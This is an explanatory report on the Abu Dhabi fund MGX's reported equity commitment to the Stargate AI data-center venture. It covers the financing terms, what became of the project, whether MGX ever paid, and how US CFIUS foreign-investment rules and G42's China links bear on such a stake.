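# MGX's equity commitment to the Stargate AI infrastructure venture

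## The January 2025 announcement and the Abu Dhabi fund behind MGX

The Stargate Project began as a plan to build data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced it on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, and their chief executives presented it beside him at the White House. They named four initial equity investors: SoftBank, OpenAI, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX. Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had created MGX ten months earlier to invest in artificial intelligence.

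MGX's inclusion meant that a foreign state's investment company might own part of the chips and data centers that a leading American AI developer would use to train and run its models. MGX joined while the US government was deciding how many advanced chips the UAE could buy.

### What the partners announced

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank published in the same words, describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". The company was the joint venture Stargate LLC, which is distinct from the many data centers that OpenAI later called Stargate, including one in the UAE. The partners wrote that they were looking at further sites while they finalized "definitive agreements", so at least some of the binding contracts did not yet exist.

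SoftBank took financial responsibility for the venture and OpenAI operational responsibility. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, was to be chairman. The partners listed equity funders, who would own the company, separately from technology partners, who would supply or help run its equipment. Two companies were on both lists.

| Company | Equity funder | Technology partner | Other stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
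| SoftBank | Yes | No | Financial responsibility; Son as chairman |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Operational responsibility; the customer |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | Helps to build and operate the computing system |
| MGX | Yes | No | None |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Helps to build and operate the computing system |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Continues to supply OpenAI with cloud computing |
| Arm | No | Yes | None |

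MGX appears once in the statement, in a list of four equity funders that gives no individual amounts. The figure that circulated for MGX, about $7 billion, came from the news site The Information.

The White House event added little about the fund. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, Trump introduced Son, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Oracle's executive chairman Larry Ellison. Only Son mentioned MGX in their opening statements, calling it an "additionally investing partner". He also said the partners had signed their agreement the day before. Trump told reporters the company would invest "$500 billion at least", while Son called that sum a goal. The terms on record come from the companies, as the White House had posted no document or fact sheet on the project when Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Hosts Tech Titans at Press Conference Linking Energy and AI* went to press.

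Ellison said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and that the number would grow to twenty. The new company offered OpenAI a way to get more compute without depending on Microsoft, which had been its exclusive provider of data infrastructure since 2019. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up this exclusivity as part of the deal but kept a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted capacity elsewhere.

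Axios also reported that part of the first $100 billion would be debt from outside lenders, which SoftBank would have to raise. It said SoftBank and OpenAI were the largest equity investors, "with Oracle and MGX also having contributed", which could suggest that MGX had already paid. But three weeks later, on 12 February, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said in SoftBank's *FY24Q3 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025) that the partners were still discussing the equity split and had not disclosed it. Asked whether the $500 billion was close to a commitment by SoftBank, Goto replied, "The $500 billion is a plan," and said a plan might not be fully achieved.

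### Equity, debt and commitments

A company that wants to build something expensive can raise the money in two ways. It can sell equity, a share of ownership that entitles the investor to part of the profit left after the company has paid everyone else what it owes them, and usually to some say in how the company operates. Or it can take on debt, which it must repay with interest whether or not the business does well. Lenders are paid before owners, so they accept a lower return.

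Project finance combines debt and equity to fund a single asset, such as a pipeline, a power station or a data center. The borrower is a company that exists only for that project, and the lenders rely mainly on the project's income for repayment. The owners contribute a small share of the funding as equity.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a data center costs $10 billion. The owners supply $1 billion and lenders supply $9 billion at 6 percent, so interest comes to $540 million a year. If the customer's payments leave $700 million after running costs, the owners keep $160 million, a 16 percent return. If the payments leave only $500 million, the lenders are $40 million short and the owners get nothing. These figures exclude repayment of the loan itself, which would take more money each year. An investor who supplied a fifth of the equity would put in $200 million, or 2 percent of the data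 center's cost, and would normally get 20 percent of the company that owns it.

An equity commitment is a promise to supply equity capital when the company asks for it. If the investor in the example has promised $200 million and the company has asked for $50 million by the end of the first year, the investor has committed $200 million and invested $50 million. If the partners then drop the project, the investor may never pay the other $150 million. Headlines about large projects tend to report the commitment, or even the planned total cost, as money already spent.

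SoftBank was considering such a structure for Stargate. The Japan Times (2025) carried a report, based on unnamed people, of one scenario in which SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would together contribute about 10 percent of the overall cost as equity and borrow much of the rest. The four would then contribute about $10 billion in total toward the first $100 billion. The Edge Malaysia's *SoftBank weighs debt-heavy financing in US$500b AI push*, a longer version of the story, included an estimate from Bloomberg's research arm that SoftBank's own share of the first $100 billion might then fall below $5 billion. Goto confirmed the general idea at a press conference, saying that the initial members would typically fund 10 to 20 percent of a project's cost, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in ARPU's *SoftBank Defends Stargate Investment Amid Musk's Funding Doubts*.

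On the February call, Goto described the layers of financing that might make up the rest. Senior loans have first claim on a project's income. Mezzanine loans rank behind them and pay more interest for the extra risk. Preferred equity is ownership that usually carries a set return, paid before ordinary owners get anything. Each layer suits different lenders or investors, and the mix could vary by data center.

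All of this depends on somebody paying for the computing power. A caller asked Goto whether OpenAI would sign a guarantee to use the data centers, and whether the owners would need to put in more equity if it did not. Goto said that it was too early to discuss contracts, but that SoftBank would look carefully at what lenders required. The question mattered because Goto had said that the venture was focusing on a single customer. A lender to Stargate would therefore have to judge whether OpenAI could pay its bills for many years, and a cautious lender would want the owners to put in more equity.

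### Who stands behind MGX

The Abu Dhabi government created MGX. It conceived the company in 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and launched it on 11 March 2024. In the launch statement, carried in Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi launches comprehensive global investment strategy on AI* (2024), a new state council on artificial intelligence assigned MGX three fields: AI infrastructure such as data centers, semiconductors, and AI models and applications. MGX's commitment to Stargate falls under AI infrastructure.

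MGX's two founding partners are Mubadala and G42. Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds and had about $330 billion in assets at the time of the Stargate announcement. It was a major investor in the chip designer AMD and created the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries in 2009. G42, founded in 2018, is an Abu Dhabi company that sells cloud computing, builds data centers and develops AI applications. SWFI's *Abu Dhabi Founds AI Investor MGX* (2024) lists Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake among G42's shareholders. By January 2025 G42 had taken investment from Microsoft and signed deals with Nvidia and OpenAI, although its past links with China had drawn objections in Washington.

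MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is a brother of the UAE's president, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's national security adviser and head of the council that launched MGX. The Edge Malaysia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX helps bankroll Trump's US$100 bil AI plan* (2025), a Bloomberg report, described a $1.5 trillion empire under the sheikh that includes wealth funds and G42. The chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, previously ran direct investments at Mubadala. The other three directors at the launch were Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak; G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao; and Jassem Al Zaabi, vice chairman of the UAE's central bank. Everyone on that first board came from the Emirati state or the two founding partners, Mubadala and G42.

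A traditional sovereign wealth fund invests a government's surplus, which in the Gulf comes mostly from oil and gas, and the returns belong to the state. MGX started in much the same way. In March 2024, unnamed people told Bloomberg, in a story that The Edge Malaysia reprinted, that new capital from Abu Dhabi's government would pay for MGX's first deals, while Mubadala and G42 kept their existing portfolios. This is the best available evidence of whose money MGX offered when it joined Stargate ten months later.

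Abu Dhabi designed MGX to attract outside institutions and invest their money alongside the state's, which lets it take on larger deals, according to Tolomia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That makes it partly an asset manager, closer in form to a private equity firm than to Mubadala. On 1 July 2026 it closed its first such fund at $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. MGX described the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, in a statement quoted in The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Reports based on Bloomberg's sources gave slightly more detail. Semafor mentioned sovereign wealth funds from the region. Bu Shuqing's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, on a Chinese financial news site, added pension funds and said Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside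 money on this scale.

It is hard to tell how much of the $49 billion is foreign, since "the Gulf" could include Abu Dhabi's own institutions. The total also consists of commitments, in the sense above, not cash in hand. Even with the new investors, Sheikh Tahnoon was still chairman when the fund closed. By then the fund had invested in 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names six: OpenAI, SpaceX, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, TikTok, and the data-center companies Khazna and Vantage. Stargate LLC is not one of the six, but the article does not name the other eight.

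### MGX's other AI investments

By late 2026 MGX owned shares in competing AI model developers and in the data centers such developers rent. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, sets out the main positions. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round of March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company. It joined a $20 billion round at Elon Musk's xAI and holds shares in Musk's SpaceX. It co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, took part in a $65 billion one, and bought more shares at the company's stock market listing in November; an MGX spokesperson put the paper gain at about $20 billion. In 2024 MGX had joined Microsoft and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, in a $30 billion plan for data centers and energy supply. MGX, that partnership and a BlackRock infrastructure business later bought Aligned Data Centers for about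 $40 billion. MGX is also helping to develop AI campuses in France. A stake in Stargate LLC would therefore have been one of several ways for MGX to own American compute.

In October 2026 MGX was in talks to buy more OpenAI shares. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of UAE funds including MGX might together invest up to $10 billion. The round was to raise $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which OpenAI had set itself without a lead investor.

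By the end of the month OpenAI had cut its funding target to about $20 billion as some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). On 7 November Reuters (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported a first payment of $11 billion in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) described the $11 billion as the first part of a round of up to $20 billion and noted that it was unconfirmed. It is unclear whether any of the money came from Abu Dhabi. Varghese's 23 November list of MGX's holdings includes Anthropic shares bought in that company's stock market listing but no OpenAI investment after the March round.

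## How much MGX was to invest, and what became of the plan

When the partners announced Stargate in January 2025, they did not say how much MGX would invest. The $7 billion figure in later accounts comes from a news article about what Sam Altman had told OpenAI staff, and outlets disagree on whether it covers MGX alone or MGX and Oracle together.

### Where the $7 billion figure comes from

The Information reported that on 22 January 2025, the day after the White House event, Altman told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion to Stargate LLC. He said OpenAI would effectively hold a 40 percent interest in the venture, which would act as a kind of extension of OpenAI. The reporters inferred that SoftBank would also hold 40 percent, which would leave about 20 percent for Oracle, MGX and anyone else who joined.

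Two outlets reported the smaller investors' contributions differently. A Bloomberg story reprinted by The Edge Malaysia said MGX planned to contribute about $7 billion, while Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, wrote that Oracle and MGX would invest $7 billion between them. Both cited The Information, so they are not independent reports. The two accounts are compatible only if Oracle was to contribute almost nothing. Bloomberg's wording could also mean that Oracle would match MGX, with each investing $7 billion.

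Data Center Dynamics named both companies and used the combined figure in a further calculation, subtracting $45 billion from the first $100 billion to get $55 billion still to be raised. This makes a wording error in its report less likely. Bloomberg asked MGX about the $7 billion, and MGX declined to comment.

### What share the money would have bought

The table shows each investor's stake under the three versions, assuming that all investors pay the same price per share and so each one's stake equals its share of the equity invested. These figures are calculated, not disclosed by any partner.

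| Assumption | Total equity | MGX pays | MGX's share | OpenAI's and SoftBank's share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle and MGX give $7 billion together, split equally | $45 billion | $3.5 billion | 7.8% | 42.2% |
| Oracle and MGX give $7 billion each | $52 billion | $7 billion | 13.5% | 36.5% |
| $19 billion buys exactly 40%, and MGX gives $7 billion | $47.5 billion | $7 billion | 14.7% | 40% |

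The total in the last row is $19 billion divided by 0.40, which leaves $2.5 billion for Oracle or other investors. Altman's 40 percent figure does not help much in choosing between the first two rows, since he could have rounded either 42.2 or 36.5 percent to 40 when talking to staff. The equal split in the first row is also a guess. If Oracle was to pay most of a joint $7 billion, MGX's share would have been well below 8 percent.

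The partners had probably not settled any of these shares. When SoftBank spoke to investors three weeks later, the equity split was still under discussion, and Goto, its finance chief, said only that SoftBank and OpenAI would be at the center. The 40 percent Altman had mentioned was therefore at most an expectation.

The total also looks high for the financing SoftBank had in mind. Equity of $45 billion would cover 45 percent of the first $100 billion, but Goto said that month that the initial members would fund 10 to 20 percent of a project's cost. At those rates, $45 billion would support $225 billion to $450 billion of construction. Either Altman's figures were meant to cover much more than the first $100 billion, or the partners had moved within weeks to a plan with much more debt.

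In the scenario The Japan Times published, the four investors would supply only about $10 billion of the first $100 billion. If MGX held 8 to 15 percent of the equity, it would have owed about $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion at that stage, not $7 billion.

### The dispute over whether the money existed

Elon Musk, who then had a White House role and ran the rival AI company xAI, claimed within days that the partners did not have the money they had pledged, which Altman denied.

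Musk had a point about cash, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI had raised about $20 billion in its history, as Data Center Dynamics noted, and some of that was cloud computing credits. Observers also thought it was running at a loss. It would probably have to sell more shares or borrow to supply $19 billion.

SoftBank was in a better position, with about ¥5 trillion in cash in February 2025, although it had other uses for much of it. Its net debt was 12.9 percent of the value of its investments, below its own limit of 25 percent. Goto told callers that SoftBank still had "substantial capacity" to invest. MGX had the Abu Dhabi government behind it, so it could probably afford $7 billion.

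But the partners did not need all of this cash at once, because Stargate LLC first had to find sites and its owners had to agree on what to build.

### Delay and disagreement in 2025

On 7 August 2025, six and a half months after the announcement, SoftBank admitted that the venture was taking longer than it had expected. Goto told reporters that SoftBank was still trying to reach a consensus with partners including Oracle and MGX, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). He expected "concrete" negotiations over the first data center site to start soon.

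Goto told investors the same day, in SoftBank Group's *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), that choosing sites was slow because many parties were involved and had not discussed everything they needed to. SoftBank and OpenAI also had separate lists of possible sites and had to agree on which came first.

SoftBank's accounts for April to June 2025 showed an outflow of ¥96.3 billion, roughly $650 million at the time. A participant on that call took it to be equity in Stargate and asked how many data centers it had funded. Goto said that Stargate was the main destination of the money, but that SoftBank had not disclosed the exact amount. He called it a relatively small sum to get the project started and did not say how many data centers it covered. Even if all of it went to Stargate, it was less than 4 percent of the reported $19 billion.

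Meanwhile OpenAI was getting compute elsewhere. In July it had agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, a deal the companies valued at more than $300 billion over five years. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the industry measures data centers by the power they can draw. On the August call, Goto first said that SoftBank viewed the business between Oracle and OpenAI as distinct from Stargate, but later said that SoftBank Group had not yet resolved whether deals without SoftBank counted as part of Stargate.

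### How Stargate became a label

OpenAI soon counted nearly all of its AI infrastructure as part of Stargate. On 23 September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites. SoftBank Group's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* (2025) described Stargate as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform". Oracle would develop three of the sites, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and an unnamed Midwestern location. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

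The companies wrote that with these sites, Stargate had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and was "ahead of schedule". Less than seven weeks earlier, SoftBank had conceded a delay. The change came largely from what the companies now counted as part of Stargate. The total included Oracle's 4.5-gigawatt deal, the existing site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. The two SoftBank sites accounted for 1.5 gigawatts, about a fifth of the total.

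That week, OpenAI executives told the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Wang that the name Stargate now covered almost everything the company did with chips and data centers, except its arrangements with Microsoft. This included projects OpenAI had started months before the January announcement, data centers it might build itself, and capacity it rented from other cloud companies.

In their September announcement, the three companies did not mention MGX, even when they recalled the White House event at which, they wrote, "OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank first announced" the $500 billion commitment. The omission does not prove that MGX had withdrawn, because the announcement concerned building sites and MGX had no part in building them. But growth in projects under the Stargate label is not evidence that MGX invested, because MGX had promised equity to one company and most of the projects now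 belonged to others.

Stargate LLC itself seems to have stalled. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing three people involved, that it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over who was responsible for what and how to structure the venture. OpenAI then tried to build data centers on its own, but lenders would not finance such large projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. It went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. It agreed with Oracle to share the cost of delays and overruns as well as any savings.

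By this account, OpenAI also missed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts through Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025. The partners had said in September that they were on a clear path to reach it. The three companies declined to comment. The people who described the dispute were unnamed, but SoftBank's public statements fit their account well. Goto had already acknowledged the disagreements, and a few months later he described the venture as working one project at a time.

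### SoftBank's new terms for equity

Goto set out the new approach on 12 February 2026, exactly a year after declining to disclose the equity ratio. In SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026), a caller asked whether SoftBank had put any cash into Stargate. The caller also cited reports that SoftBank would have to supply $18 billion of equity for every $100 billion Stargate invested, and asked whether that figure was now too high.

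Goto answered only the second part. He said the "previous assumption" of $18 billion per $100 billion "has already been removed". SoftBank still intended to pursue the projects but would set up each one separately and provide the equity each required. The basic idea was for SoftBank and OpenAI to fund projects 50/50, though the split could vary, and Oracle might carry out some projects alone. When the caller asked whether financing would be about 80 percent debt and 20 percent equity, Goto said equity would be around 20 percent on average under current market conditions. He gave no figure for cash paid, although in August he had acknowledged a small contribution.

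Goto called $18 billion per $100 billion the previous assumption, accepting that SoftBank had once planned on a number very close to Altman's January 2025 figure of $19 billion. This suggests that Altman was describing the first $100 billion, and that the partners later moved toward more debt. If SoftBank was to own 40 percent, $18 billion implies total equity of $45 billion, which matches the version in which Oracle and MGX give $7 billion together. Because the numbers are rounded, this is only weak evidence for the smaller MGX commitment.

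The new terms give MGX no obvious role. On a $100 billion project with 20 percent equity, SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $10 billion, leaving no equity for a third investor. The 50/50 split was only a starting point, so the two could still sell part of a project to MGX or another investor. But MGX would then have to negotiate a new investment in a particular data center rather than carry out its January 2025 commitment.

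### Who is paying for the data centers

Abilene, the site Ellison described at the White House, was the first to operate. Oracle and Crusoe, a young company that builds AI data centers, had been working on it for more than a year by September 2025, according to Seetharaman and Wang. Construction therefore began before the partners announced Stargate LLC, and its start cannot have depended on MGX's money. Oracle started delivering Nvidia's chips there in June 2025 and runs the site as part of its cloud business.

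Neither the September announcement nor the Reuters report names the lenders or investors who financed Abilene, and neither links MGX to it. Reuters put the cost of a new data center at roughly $50 billion, with about $15 billion going to land, buildings and standard equipment and most of the rest to chips. Different companies may cover these two costs. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had not yet drawn on debt financing, which suggests that Oracle, Crusoe and their backers covered most of the early cost, with OpenAI paying as a customer.

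Ownership is clearer at the Milam County site, where OpenAI and SoftBank reached a compromise. According to The Decoder, SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the site, while OpenAI signs a long-term lease and controls the design. OpenAI has invested in SB Energy alongside SoftBank. Stargate LLC is not needed here, because SB Energy can own the data center and borrow for it.

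SoftBank executives meanwhile disclosed in the company's *Q4 FY25 Investor Briefing Q&A* (13 May 2026) that it had paid ¥678.7 billion, more than $4 billion, in advance for American power and AI infrastructure projects. Goto said the payments secured rights to equipment for data centers that SoftBank would develop, and that he expected to move the cost into project finance later. He agreed with a caller who described this as bridge financing, which is temporary funding used until permanent funding arrives.

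Permanent funding for Milam County was then at an early stage. On a call with investors the same day, Goto said he understood that talks with banks on the Texas data center had begun, according to SoftBank Group's Japanese record of the call, *2026 年３月期決算 Global Conference Call 質疑応答録* (2026). He added that OpenAI would not necessarily be the customer at every site.

By August 2026 OpenAI had signed the lease for Milam County and the first building was on schedule. SoftBank was also close to signing a lease for a much larger 10-gigawatt project in Pike County, Ohio. Goto described both projects in a presentation transcribed in AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*, and he named no outside equity partner in either.

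SoftBank also lost money by moving early. In November it recorded a $3.7 billion loss because it had changed its plans for buying power-generation equipment for American data centers, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment.

### Whether MGX paid anything

No public evidence shows that MGX paid money into Stargate LLC or holds a stake in it. SoftBank's executives did not mention MGX on the February or May 2026 calls, even when callers asked who would supply the equity. The closest thing to a report of payment is the ambiguous line in Axios from January 2025, published before the partners had settled the equity split.

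Varghese does not mention Stargate in a November 2026 survey of MGX's investments. The survey describes a board meeting the month before at which directors reviewed Anthropic, Databricks and SpaceX and discussed OpenAI's growth. MGX does have a well-documented stake in American data centers through a different company, Aligned Data Centers. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners completed their purchase of Aligned and then committed a further $5 billion to expand it.

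MGX could still have made a small payment without it becoming public. SoftBank's 2025 contribution is known because SoftBank is a listed company and publishes its cash flows, which MGX does not have to do. If MGX had matched that contribution in proportion to the shares in the table, it would have paid at most about $120 million to $240 million, an amount a fund of its size could easily leave unmentioned. A payment close to $7 billion would be much harder to explain, since Stargate LLC reportedly had no staff and no data centers to spend it on.

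## What influence a minority stake gives a foreign state's fund

MGX may never have bought a share of Stargate LLC. The influence such a share would have given Abu Dhabi still matters, because MGX owns minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and American data centers and could yet buy into a Stargate project.

An investor in a data-center company might gain a share of the profit, a say in decisions, technical information or use of the computers. A contract can grant any one of these without the others.

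### Profit, votes, information and compute

MGX's commitment would most clearly have bought it a share of any profit from Stargate. Press reports imply a stake of 8 to 15 percent, which would have entitled MGX to the same percentage of the profit.

Shares usually carry votes, but with 8 to 15 percent, MGX could not have outvoted SoftBank and OpenAI together if each held about 40 percent. Its votes would have counted for more when those two disagreed, as they did in 2025. Under the calculated versions of the split, MGX and either partner would together have held 50 to 55 percent.

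A board seat or a veto could have given MGX more say than its votes alone. The partners have published no shareholder agreement, and there is no public sign that MGX had a seat on a Stargate LLC board. TikTok disclosed more about its American business, in which MGX took 15 percent in January 2026. TikTok said a seven-member board with an American majority would oversee the business, according to EnterpriseAM.

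The owner of an AI data center can learn how many chips the site holds, how engineers connect and cool them, and when the customer plans to expand. It would not normally see how OpenAI trains its models, or get copies of them, because those belong to OpenAI as the customer. An investor whose representative attends board meetings learns much more than one who receives only financial accounts, and nobody has disclosed which arrangement MGX was to have.

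MGX had no evident right to use the computers. Two days after the announcement, the Financial Times reported that Stargate would serve only OpenAI (Shah, 2025, *Stargate artificial intelligence project to exclusively serve OpenAI, FT reports*), but on SoftBank's February 2025 call, Goto said he could not predict whether there would be other clients in three or four years. Unless MGX or another Emirati company became a client, MGX would have been like a part-owner of an office building rented entirely to one tenant.

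### How CFIUS would treat the stake

CFIUS, a committee of government agencies led by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign investments for national security risk and can recommend that the president block them. It considers, among other things, whether the investor could control an American business. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) sets no minimum ownership percentage for control. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, approving the budget or dismissing senior managers, even if the investor never uses that power.

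The regulation gives examples of stakes close to MGX's reported range. A foreign investor with 7 percent controls a company if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 percent has control if it can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 percent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for small shareholders, such as a veto over the sale of all the company's assets.

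Since 2020, CFIUS has also been able to review some investments that give no control, under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020). According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, an investment qualifies if it gives the foreign investor access to important nonpublic technical information, a board or observer seat, or a role in certain decisions other than by voting its shares. The rule applies only to investments in businesses that develop or make critical technologies, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold Americans' sensitive personal data.

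Stargate LLC might not have met that description. It was going to buy advanced chips, not design them. The infrastructure list reproduced by the law firm Vorys includes data centers at undersea cable landing points, but Abilene is hundreds of miles inland. Stargate LLC might more plausibly have qualified because of personal data, since computers that run ChatGPT may store users' conversations, but that would depend on whether Stargate LLC itself held the data.

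The table shows how these rules would apply to the reported range if MGX were buying into an existing American business. "Sensitive" means a business of the kind just described.

| MGX's stake and rights | Would MGX have control? | Could CFIUS review it without control? |
|---|---|---|
| About 8%, purely passive | No | No |
| About 8%, with one board seat | Probably not | Yes, if the business is sensitive |
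| 13.5% to 14.7%, with one of seven board seats and standard protections | Probably not | Yes, if the business is sensitive |
| Any of these stakes, with a veto over the budget or senior appointments | Probably yes | Not applicable, because the control rules apply |

The control rules exempt a stake of 10 percent or less if the investor is purely passive, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *§ 800.301 Transactions that are covered control transactions*. MGX could have used that exemption only at the low end of the 8 to 15 percent range.

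Most filings are voluntary, but eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires one when a government-backed investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines this as at least 25 percent of the votes in the business, acquired by an investor in which a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent. If a managing firm runs the fund, the 49 percent test applies to the state's share of that firm, so bringing in outside money would not necessarily take MGX below that threshold. However, MGX's reported share of Stargate LLC was well under 25 percent.

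A second filing rule has no 25 percent minimum. It can apply when an investor gains a board seat or technical access at a company that makes technology requiring a US license for export to the investor's country. For the rule to apply, Stargate LLC would have had to develop or make such technology, not just own Nvidia's chips.

CFIUS might not have had jurisdiction, because Stargate LLC was new. Building a business from scratch, known as a greenfield investment, does not count as acquiring an American business. A joint venture comes under the control rules only if a partner contributes an existing American business and a foreign investor could control that business through the venture. In one of the regulation's examples, an American company contributes land and equipment to a 50/50 venture with a foreign partner, and the control rules do not apply. They do apply in the next example, where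 the company also contributes intellectual property and other intangible assets that turn its contribution into a business. Separate real estate rules might still cover the land.

How CFIUS treated Stargate LLC would therefore have depended on what OpenAI and Oracle put into it. If they had contributed an existing business, SoftBank would have raised the question of foreign control more directly than MGX, because SoftBank is also foreign and expected about 40 percent and the chairmanship. CFIUS would also have considered whether SoftBank and MGX had agreed to act together. Buying into an operating data center later would be different, because the American business would already exist. The law firm ArentFox Schiff advises data-center developers to check even minority investments by foreign-affiliated funds against the CFIUS rules.

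No CFIUS review of MGX's role in Stargate is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because CFIUS generally keeps filings confidential. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a report critical of the administration, lists ten decisions it describes as favorable to the UAE, and none is a review of Stargate. Lawmakers asked for CFIUS scrutiny of another investment backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

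CFIUS examined a smaller Emirati stake, G42's 2024 agreement to buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips. The two companies notified CFIUS voluntarily, then switched to non-voting shares and tried to withdraw the notice, according to NBC Miami. AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) put G42's eventual stake at just over 5 percent and reported that CFIUS had been considering the withdrawal request since September. The delay held up Cerebras's stock market listing.

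CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras on 31 March 2025, but by December Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). A small holding can attract long scrutiny, although Cerebras, unlike Stargate LLC, was an established chip designer.

### The fast track for foreign investors

In February 2025, a month after the Stargate announcement, Trump issued the America First Investment Policy. It called for a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries, including sovereign wealth funds, to invest in advanced technology. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these investors would have to avoid partnering with America's foreign adversaries.

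The Treasury announced a "Known Investor Program" that May and began a pilot. CFIUS asks frequent investors detailed questions about themselves before they file a deal, so that it can spend less time vetting them afterward. The program does not change which deals CFIUS can review or the legal review process. The eligibility criteria proposed in February 2026 concern an investor's history with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries. They include no list of approved countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

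The Senate Democrats' report says the UAE had lobbied for faster approvals and welcomed the fast-track program. The program was still a pilot in September 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security, expected it to launch early in 2027, according to The National's *US expects to roll out fast-track foreign investment programme next year* (2026). The participants are confidential, so MGX may or may not be one. So far, the program offers Gulf investors the prospect of a quicker review under the same tests.

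### Sheikh Tahnoon, G42 and China

The security concern about MGX starts with its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, who is also the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was also on MGX's board. If the board received confidential information about an American data center, a senior security official of a foreign government would have it.

Most of the specific evidence concerns G42's links with China. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut ties with Chinese companies such as Huawei, which had supplied G42's technology infrastructure. According to Fortune's account of the story (2023), the CIA had produced a classified report on Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive.

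In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on a trade blacklist. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2024), alleges that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military, and warns that dealings with G42 exposed OpenAI, Microsoft and Dell to Chinese theft of their technology.

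A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The report, which Middle East Eye relayed in *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, relied on unnamed sources. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

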